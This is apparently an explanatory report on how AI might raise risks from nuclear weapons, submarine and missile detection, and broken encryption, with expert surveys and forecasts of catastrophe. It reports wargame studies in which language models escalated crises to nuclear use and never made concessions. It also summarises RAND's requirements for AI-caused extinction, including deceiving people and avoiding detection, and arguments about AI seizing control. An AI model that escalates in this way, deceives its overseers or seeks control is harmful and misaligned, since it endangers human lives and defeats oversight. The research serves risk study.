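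Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms several times. In 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning screens show large numbers of incoming missiles. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI system might not make the same judgement, because developers have no data from real nuclear attacks and must train it on simulations and missile tests.

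Suppose the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm one day in 1,000. An alarm then has about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms 100 times rarer, that chance rises to 9 per cent, so an alarm is still ten times as likely to be false as real. But because false alarms would then come only about once in 270 years, the officers on duty will probably never have seen one, and they may well believe that the alarm is real.

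Better warning could therefore increase the danger. If false alarms become 100 times rarer, but the chance that a leader responds to one by firing rises from one in 10,000 to one in 50, accidental war becomes twice as likely. Operators have trusted machines too much before. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence systems mistook a British jet and an American jet for missiles. The Patriot crews did not overrule the systems, and three airmen died.

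Some strategists see an advantage in giving machines more control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader whose country is already in ruins gains little by killing millions of people abroad, so an enemy may doubt that he would retaliate. An automatic system would remove that doubt. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest such threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

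The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Its defenders say it reduced the pressure on leaders to fire quickly, because they could wait for proof of an attack and still be sure of retaliation. A fully automatic version could start a war if its sensors were wrong.

### Language models in simulated crises

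*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested how language models behave in charge of imaginary countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and other researchers compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, though the simulation had no nuclear options.

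Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games in which newer models played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played a copy of itself once. On each of the 329 turns, both players predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full-scale nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent.

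| Model | Nuclear signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | Full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each column gives the share of games in which the model reached at least that level. Tactical weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, in 95 per cent of games, but this figure does not measure nuclear use. The tactical column may also overstate use, because Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above tactical use. A model that went straight to the threat would be counted in the tactical column even if it never used a tactical weapon.

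The percentages are consistent with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides of its game against itself. GPT-5.2's 14 per cent therefore represents two games, and in both the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action into full-scale war. Only Gemini deliberately chose full-scale war, and it did so once.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions.

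The games are poor evidence about real leaders. A model has no family or country to lose, and no humans played Payne's games, so there are no human results for comparison. The set-up also encouraged aggression. One side had a risk-tolerant leader, and at least one scenario included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. Payne's models never made a concession like President Kennedy's secret agreement in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey.

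Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use when they asked models for single decisions. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In crises, each model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, but to threaten their use in 8 to 22 per cent.

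Repeated decisions explain part of the difference. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision has a 33 per cent chance of using one at least once in 20 decisions. Payne's rates were two to three times that, so his scenarios and the models' reactions to each other probably also mattered.

Inconsistency may be a more serious problem, because a leader who asks a model for advice only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others.

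The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising: they recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in policy, and the researchers had no human answers to compare with the models' answers. Both studies also used models weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

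### Finding submarines

Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies detect submarines mainly by sound. As sound spreads in all directions, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. If engineers make a submarine 100 times quieter, a listener must be ten times closer to hear it over the same background noise, and the area each listener covers is 100 times smaller. In the real ocean, layers of different temperature also bend sound, which can carry it much further or leave silent zones.

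AI could help by recognising faint patterns in the noise and combining readings from many sensors. If 100 sensors pick up the same signal but their noise is independent, averaging their readings makes the signal stand out ten times as clearly. This works less well if a passing ship or a storm disturbs all the sensors at once.

Quantum sensors differ from quantum computers and are much closer to practical use. A quantum magnetometer measures how a magnetic field shifts the energy levels of atoms, so it can detect the slight disturbance that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's field. The Quantum Insider's *China Tests Drone-Mounted Quantum Sensor That Could Reshape Submarine Detection* (2025) reported a Chinese test of such a sensor carried by a drone. The sensor still needed testing in rough seas, against moving targets and with strong background noise.

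A submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor ten times as sensitive can detect it only 2.15 times as far away. Detecting it ten times as far away requires a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive. Long before a sensor reaches that range, natural changes in the Earth's magnetic field and the magnetic effects of waves may mask the signal, since a more sensitive sensor also picks up more of this noise.

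If an aircraft flies at 300 kilometres an hour and can detect a submarine up to one kilometre away on either side, it searches 600 square kilometres an hour.

| Search of 10 million square kilometres | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One aircraft | Almost two years |
| One aircraft, sensor ten times as sensitive | Almost 11 months |
| 100 drones, original sensor | A week |
| 100 drones, sensor ten times as sensitive | Just over three days |

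The number of drones matters far more than the sensor. AI could help by steering many drones and sorting their data. Even in the fastest search, a submarine moving at ten kilometres an hour could travel more than 700 kilometres before the drones finished. The drones would also need enough fuel or battery power to patrol far from land.

Combining different kinds of sensor could greatly reduce false alarms in the search for submarines. If one sensor wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000 square kilometres, a search of ten million square kilometres produces 100 false contacts. Requiring a second, independent sensor with the same error rate to agree would leave one false contact in about 1,000 searches. However, the search would also miss more submarines, because if each sensor detects half of them, both will detect the same submarine only a quarter of the time.

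19FortyFive (2026) describes Chinese claims of a layered system of this kind, with several sensors and AI-supported tracking, but says the technologies are unproven. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* advises scepticism about claims that quantum radar will be a "submarine killer" and says most quantum sensor prototypes are too fragile for combat. *The Impact of Quantum Sensing on Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, is more open to the possibility of quantum sensors exposing submarines.

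Forecasts for later decades differ more. In 2020 a panel at the Australian National University thought the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s. *Sensibility about Sensing* (2024), from CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre, notes that some claims about new technologies even imply the end of deterrence. For now the physics supports the sceptics' view, and gradual improvement is more likely than a sudden breakthrough.

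After finding a country's submarines, an attacker would also have to follow every one at sea and destroy them all before any could fire. Navies can respond with decoys, quieter engines and patrols in waters they protect. Britain and France are more exposed than the United States because they may have only one missile submarine on patrol at a time.

### Finding mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks are probably in more danger than submarines. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, and AI can search far more images than human analysts can. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour can go 25 kilometres in the half-hour between two satellite passes, so it could be anywhere in an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If a satellite passes every five minutes, the area shrinks to 55 square kilometres.

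But the truck can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in the air. If the flight takes 30 minutes, the attacker has to track the truck throughout and redirect the missile on the way. Tunnels, forests and decoys make this harder. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's mobile missile launchers without a single confirmed success. Their sensors were far poorer than today's, but the Iraqis also showed how well simple hiding can work.

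Small countries with few missiles and short road networks have the most to fear. If North Korea concluded that AI had made its launchers easy to find, it might plan to fire them early in a crisis, even if the United States could not actually find them easily.

### Encryption and nuclear orders

Even if a nuclear weapon survives an attack, its crew cannot retaliate without receiving a genuine order. The American nuclear command network consists of an estimated 204 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Together they have to detect attacks, let leaders confer and carry orders to the forces, even during a nuclear war. The military is now replacing many of them.

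ORF's *Nuclear security at risk*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, warns that quantum computers could "spell disaster" for the networks protecting nuclear command. It claims that they factor large numbers in seconds, but published designs for breaking RSA-2048 would take hours to months. More importantly, a quantum computer would help an attacker only with the links that depend on public-key methods, and public sources do not say which encryption protects each link.

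The final launch order probably does not depend on public-key cryptography. Crews check orders against secret codes received in advance, which works like symmetric encryption. Short codes also suit the radio links to submarines. Very low frequency radio reaches a little way below the surface but carries at most about 300 bits a second. At that speed, a 16-byte symmetric check would take less than half a second to send, while an ML-DSA-87 signature would take two minutes.

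Public-key methods are more likely to protect the systems around the order, such as software updates, satellite control networks and remote logins. In *Nuclear Command and Control in the Twenty-First Century*, Dunnmon (2017) considered cyber weaknesses in the space-based part of the American system a significant risk. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* lists protecting command-and-control systems among the reasons for moving to post-quantum encryption.

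An attacker who could not forge a launch order might still be able to blind a warning satellite or silence a radio station by forging a software update. Capable AI hackers might do the same without breaking any encryption. Decrypted messages about maintenance and crew movements could also help an enemy predict where submarines will patrol, and so narrow the search area.

Losing contact with nuclear weapons can be dangerous even when nobody has attacked. In 2010 an equipment fault cut a US Air Force base's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. There was no crisis at the time, and the base had backup links. In a crisis, officers might have mistaken the same fault for the start of an attack. After a real intrusion, the victim might not be able to tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing a first strike, particularly if the target was a satellite that served both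 conventional and nuclear forces.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

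Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a similar statement in 2024, specifically about nuclear weapons. The understanding between Xi and President Trump in November 2026 was broader and less precise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

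At the same summit, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although all four have promised human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than those promises because it covers the whole command system, not just the decision to fire. According to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), 75 countries made a similar appeal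 a year later at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and all nine nuclear states boycotted the conference.

AI can shape the decision to use nuclear weapons even if governments promise that a person will make it. If a president has five minutes to respond to a warning that AI has judged genuine, and AI has also ranked the possible responses, the president may do little more than approve the first one. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments have to turn the broad principle that a person decides into operational safeguards. They could, for example, require confirmation from a second sensor that does not use the same AI, give officers access to the raw data, and regularly test whether crews reject convincing false alarms.

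Other countries would find it hard to check such safeguards. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a government could change its warning software in minutes and would be unlikely to let a rival examine it. Each country still has reason to adopt the safeguards on its own, since a war started by a false alarm could destroy it too.

### Whether nuclear war could cause extinction

The blasts, fires and radiation of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people, and famine might kill many more. Some of the soot from burning cities could rise above the rain clouds, stay there for years and block sunlight, a process known as nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and other researchers estimated that such a war could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and cause more than five billion deaths from hunger.

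Scientists disagree about the amount of soot:

soot in the upper atmosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share that becomes soot × share that rises high enough

Because the factors multiply, halving the last three would reduce 150 million tonnes to about 19 million. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a severe winter. Alan Robock and other nuclear winter researchers replied that the team had assumed too little fuel, and nobody can settle the disagreement by experiment.

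Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion survivors. Australia and New Zealand would keep producing a lot of food in Xia's model, and both are far from the likely targets. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 82 million people, so extinction would require another cause of death that reached almost everyone.

Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about one in 1,000, though this too is a personal judgement. People who are more worried point out that survivors might never rebuild, that climate models may miss something, and that future arsenals could be much larger.

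AI would add to this risk mainly by making war more likely. If the chance of a large nuclear war is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 39 per cent. Doubling the yearly chance raises the figure for the century to 63 per cent, adding 24 percentage points to the risk of a global catastrophe. If one such war in 100 led to an existential catastrophe, the doubling would add about a quarter of a percentage point to existential risk. AI could also raise the proportion of wars that end in extinction, for example by helping someone develop a pathogen and release it among the survivors.

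## Which combinations experts find most worrying

Nobody can measure how much AI adds to the risk of nuclear war, and comparing that risk with those from engineered pathogens or broken encryption is even harder. Researchers have polled AI specialists, analysed whether particular weapons could kill everyone, and asked skilled forecasters for probabilities. Their rankings differ, mostly because they asked about different levels of harm. Pathogens and nuclear weapons are the most dangerous technologies to combine with AI according to most of this evidence, and quantum code-breaking ranks well below them.

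### A survey of 272 AI specialists

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited people from a database they had compiled and from their professional networks, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and accepted self-nominations. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

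The study covered 24 categories of risk, ranging from loss of privacy to weapons, and participants rated only those they knew well. For each category, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Participants did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

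| Risk category | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Environmental harm | At least 10% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | At least 10% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 categories reached at least 10 per cent. With them, only the first five in the table stayed above 10 per cent, though none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent. AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, which many writers on existential risk consider the main danger, came to 9 per cent.

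These estimates include disasters that do not cause mass death. Hurricane Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people in 2005, but it would count as catastrophic on this scale because it did about $125 billion of damage. The percentages also cannot be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask about. Eighteen risks of 10 per cent would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but one event could fall into several categories.

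The categories don't show which technologies worried people. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" includes an AI system's ability to design weapons or deceive people, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helped make a biological weapon could belong in either category. The study therefore supports concern about AI combined with weapons in general, but not a ranking of pathogens, hacking and nuclear war.

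### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND took on the narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

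RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, there would be too few to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. That conclusion depends on the size of today's arsenals. Edward Geist, also at RAND, told The Debrief that a country could probably build an arsenal capable of causing extinction through fallout and other effects "if it really wanted to".

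The team could not rule out human extinction by pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Extinction would therefore require that fewer than about one person in a million survive. The researchers thought that several pathogens together could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

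Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, produced the clearest physical threat. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the Earth uninhabitable. The world emits roughly 9,000 tonnes a year of sulphur hexafluoride, one of the most potent, so 300 million tonnes would be more than 30,000 years' worth. An attacker would have to build an enormous industry without anyone noticing. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND also found it "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this, so the threat is weak evidence that AI compounds the danger of other technologies.

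The researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of doing so
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

The report also considers combined attacks, in which a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99 per cent of people because the attacker would then fire nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. But a disease that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 82 million people, and to kill them all, each of the world's 12,000 warheads would have to kill about 6,800 people on average. That is possible in a town but not among scattered farms and islands. RAND's point that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster is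 more persuasive, because that disaster would not have to be part of the attack.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers thought of. It also argues that AI could take control without killing many people, and could then cause extinction slowly. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), experts fear two broad paths to catastrophe: loss of control and people using AI as a weapon.

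The objection points to a real limit of RAND's method, which excludes permanent subjugation and covers only the quickest forms of extinction. The Dutch example is less convincing, because the German army was already in the country when the bombs fell and the occupation ended after five years. An AI system would likewise need soldiers, robots or willing helpers, and would have to keep them indefinitely.

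### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates.

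| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were the most likely cause of catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe roughly suggests that they expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, and about one in six AI catastrophes. AI experts thought the risk from AI was higher, at 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction.

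Sorting disasters by a single cause obscures combinations, because a pandemic engineered with AI's help could be listed under either AI or engineered pandemics. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports a later survey that avoided this problem by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about a combination directly. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain milestones, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. Over ten years, that would raise the risk from 3 to 14 per cent.

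The respondents also thought that stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on DNA orders could together bring the risk back close to its original level, according to the institute's own account, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

This is the nearest thing to a direct estimate of how much AI adds to another technology's danger. Its weakness is that it assumes an AI with a high test score would be of real help in a laboratory. The experts answered before the trial in which beginners with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it. The fivefold increase was also estimated for an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, far fewer than covid caused, and may not apply to one that killed hundreds of millions.

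### General concern

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks by how severe respondents expect them to be. Harm from AI ranks 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two rankings. Extreme weather ranks first over ten years. Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons or hazards enter the ten-year top ten only among respondents under 30.

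More than 1,300 people from universities, business, government and other organisations took part in the World Economic Forum's survey in August and September 2025. The Forum defines a global risk as something that could harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". A long recession would meet that definition without threatening human survival. RAND concluded that ordinary climate change could not cause extinction because people would move to places that remained habitable, even the poles. That conclusion is compatible with the survey's results because extreme weather can do enormous damage every year without coming close to killing everyone.

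### Selection, vague categories and rare events

People who worry about AI are more likely to join a survey about its dangers. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, only 163 took part. Other participants nominated themselves. Participants also rated the dangers in their own specialities, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do. By contrast, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many who are optimistic about their field.

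Averages can hide how little experts agree. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for extinction within 100 years. Grey and Segerie list that figure alongside estimates from well-known individuals, which range from below 0.01 to 99.9 per cent. If 90 people answered 5 per cent and ten answered 99 per cent, the mean would also be 14.4 per cent, although nobody had given an answer near it.

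The wording of questions matters too. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey about catastrophes "directly caused by AI". Experts could reasonably disagree about whether that includes a nuclear war that began with a false alarm from AI software. For one question, the institute also asked panel members to predict how others on the panel would later answer, then presented the results as though they were probabilities. It revised the report after a reader pointed out the error, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

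Forecasters get almost no feedback on rare events. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent and another at 1.5 per cent. The chance of a decade without one is 97 per cent by the first estimate and 86 per cent by the second, so such a decade would be very weak evidence about which expert was right.

Forecasters do get feedback on more ordinary questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares predictions made in 2022 on 38 questions with what had happened by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by 2025, while experts had given 8.6 per cent. Their estimates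 of AI risk may therefore be low partly because they expected AI to progress more slowly than it has.

Better information about today's AI may not settle these disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on a popular technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed about what will happen next and what would cause what, but seldom about present facts. Disagreements about combinations are harder to settle because they involve at least two fields. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that too few experts understand both AI development and the areas where AI might do harm.

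### Drones, robots, geoengineering and atomic manufacturing

Surveys and studies give much less attention to several other combinations, including AI with armed drones. AI can help a drone recognise a target and keep flying after jamming has cut its link to a pilot, which would let one person direct many drones. Manufacturing is the main limit on using drones to kill on a world scale. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024. If one in ten killed somebody, killing a tenth of humanity would require about eight billion drones, or about 4,000 years of production at Ukraine's 2024 rate.

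Armed drones and robots are a clearer route to a permanent dictatorship than broken encryption. According to an analysis cited by Saeri and colleagues, power is spread out partly because economies and states need people's work and consent. A dictator needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd or change sides. Replacing them would remove one of the main ways dictatorships end, though nobody has shown that a force of machines could work for decades.

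Robots could also give AI two of the abilities on RAND's list: acting in the physical world and surviving without human maintainers. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that AI could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. That might be enough to start an attack, but if the attack killed those people, AI would need robots to keep power stations, data centres and chip factories running, which today's robots cannot do without human help.

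A less hostile form of geoengineering would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. *A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2024) examines whether this could contribute to a catastrophe. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic grounded the aircraft for long enough, decades of suppressed warming could occur within a few years, while societies were already struggling. AI would add to this risk mainly by helping to cause the war or pandemic.

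Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by placing individual atoms or molecules. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s and warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control. A mature form of the technology could also make weapons cheaply and in secret. IBM researchers arranged 35 atoms into the company's initials in 1989, but a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. Placing one a second would take more than a quadrillion years. A trillion machines, each placing a million atoms a second, would take about 14 hours, so the idea depends on machines that build more machines to reach such numbers.

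Living cells already assemble proteins from smaller molecules, so some molecular manufacturing is possible. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's more general machines could never work, partly because their "fingers" would be too big and too sticky to handle single atoms. Nobody has built such a machine, with or without AI. Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as a tool that people nearly certain of doom expect a superintelligent AI to use.

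### The combinations compared

No study has rated all these technologies on one scale. The table combines the studies' findings with the evidence on each technology.

| AI combined with | Worst plausible harm | Main bottleneck | AI's contribution so far | Speed of defence | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Global catastrophe; extinction hard to rule out | Laboratory skill and testing designs | Modest for beginners, perhaps larger for experts | Months for vaccines | One sizeable trial, written tests and forecasts |
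| Nuclear weapons | Global catastrophe; extinction unlikely | A leader's decision to fire | Unclear | Minutes to judge a warning | Good on the weapons, poor on AI's effect |
| Hacking | Global catastrophe if outages last and spread | Keeping systems from recovering | Large | Hours to months for repairs | Good tests, but without active defenders |
| Code-breaking | Similar to hacking | A large quantum computer, unless ordinary ones are enough | New attacks and smaller machine designs | Years to replace old encryption | Strong theory, important details undisclosed |
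| Mirror life | Possibly extinction | Building a living mirror cell | None shown | Easy to prevent now, very hard to reverse | Theoretical |
| Drones and robots | Mass killing or permanent dictatorship | Manufacturing and maintenance | Targeting and navigation | Days to years | Battlefield use on a smaller scale |
| Geoengineering | Possibly extinction | Huge industrial production in secret | None clear | Years | Physical calculations |
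| Atomically precise manufacturing | Unknown, possibly extinction | Nobody has built the machines | None shown | Unknown | Speculative |

Engineered pathogens are arguably the most worrying weapon to combine with AI. They are the only weapon for which RAND both could not rule out human extinction and accepted that AI might help. One successful release could also spread faster than defences could respond.

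Combining AI with nuclear weapons ranks a close second, or first if only global catastrophe is considered. AI could contribute to catastrophe just by making nuclear war more likely, and models have escalated simulated crises, which is weak evidence that it could do so. Mirror life could be worse than either of the top two, but it would take longer to develop and be easier to ban.

### Where quantum code-breaking falls

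The World Economic Forum groups quantum technologies with biotechnology and geoengineering in a category that ranked last of its 33 risks over two years and 25th over ten. The Delphi study had no category for quantum computing, and RAND's study did not examine it. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held meetings on AI in biology, hacking, nuclear weapons and the armed forces, but none specifically on quantum computing.

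There are good reasons to rank quantum code-breaking low, though a lack of attention does not prove it is safe. Broken encryption could kill many people only through a further attack, and hackers can often carry out such attacks without breaking encryption. Post-quantum encryption is already available as a replacement, whereas nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a pathogen that does not yet exist.

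Quantum code-breaking is much more likely to happen than to cause a global catastrophe. The Forum cites a 2024 survey in which 53 per cent of quantum experts saw at least an even chance that, within a decade, a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. To use invented figures, suppose the chance of such a breakthrough is 50 per cent and one in 1,000 leads to a global catastrophe, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.05 per cent. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone releases an engineered pathogen and one release in ten leads to a global catastrophe, the risk is 0.2 per cent, four times as high, even though the release is 25 times less likely than the breakthrough. The ranking would reverse if more than one breakthrough in 250 led to catastrophe.

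The Forum also claims that AI and quantum computing are accelerating each other and that this "may lead to situations in which humans lose control". It does not explain how, and the evidence so far is mostly of AI helping quantum computing. It is more specific about the damage from broken encryption, describing more frequent cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause blackouts, contaminated water and transport accidents.

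All of these surveys took place before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings about older encryption in December 2026. If ordinary computers can exploit those weaknesses, code-breaking is a more urgent threat than the surveys suggest, but not a much more lethal one. Either way, code-breaking's low ranking as a cause of extinction is a poor reason to delay replacing old encryption.
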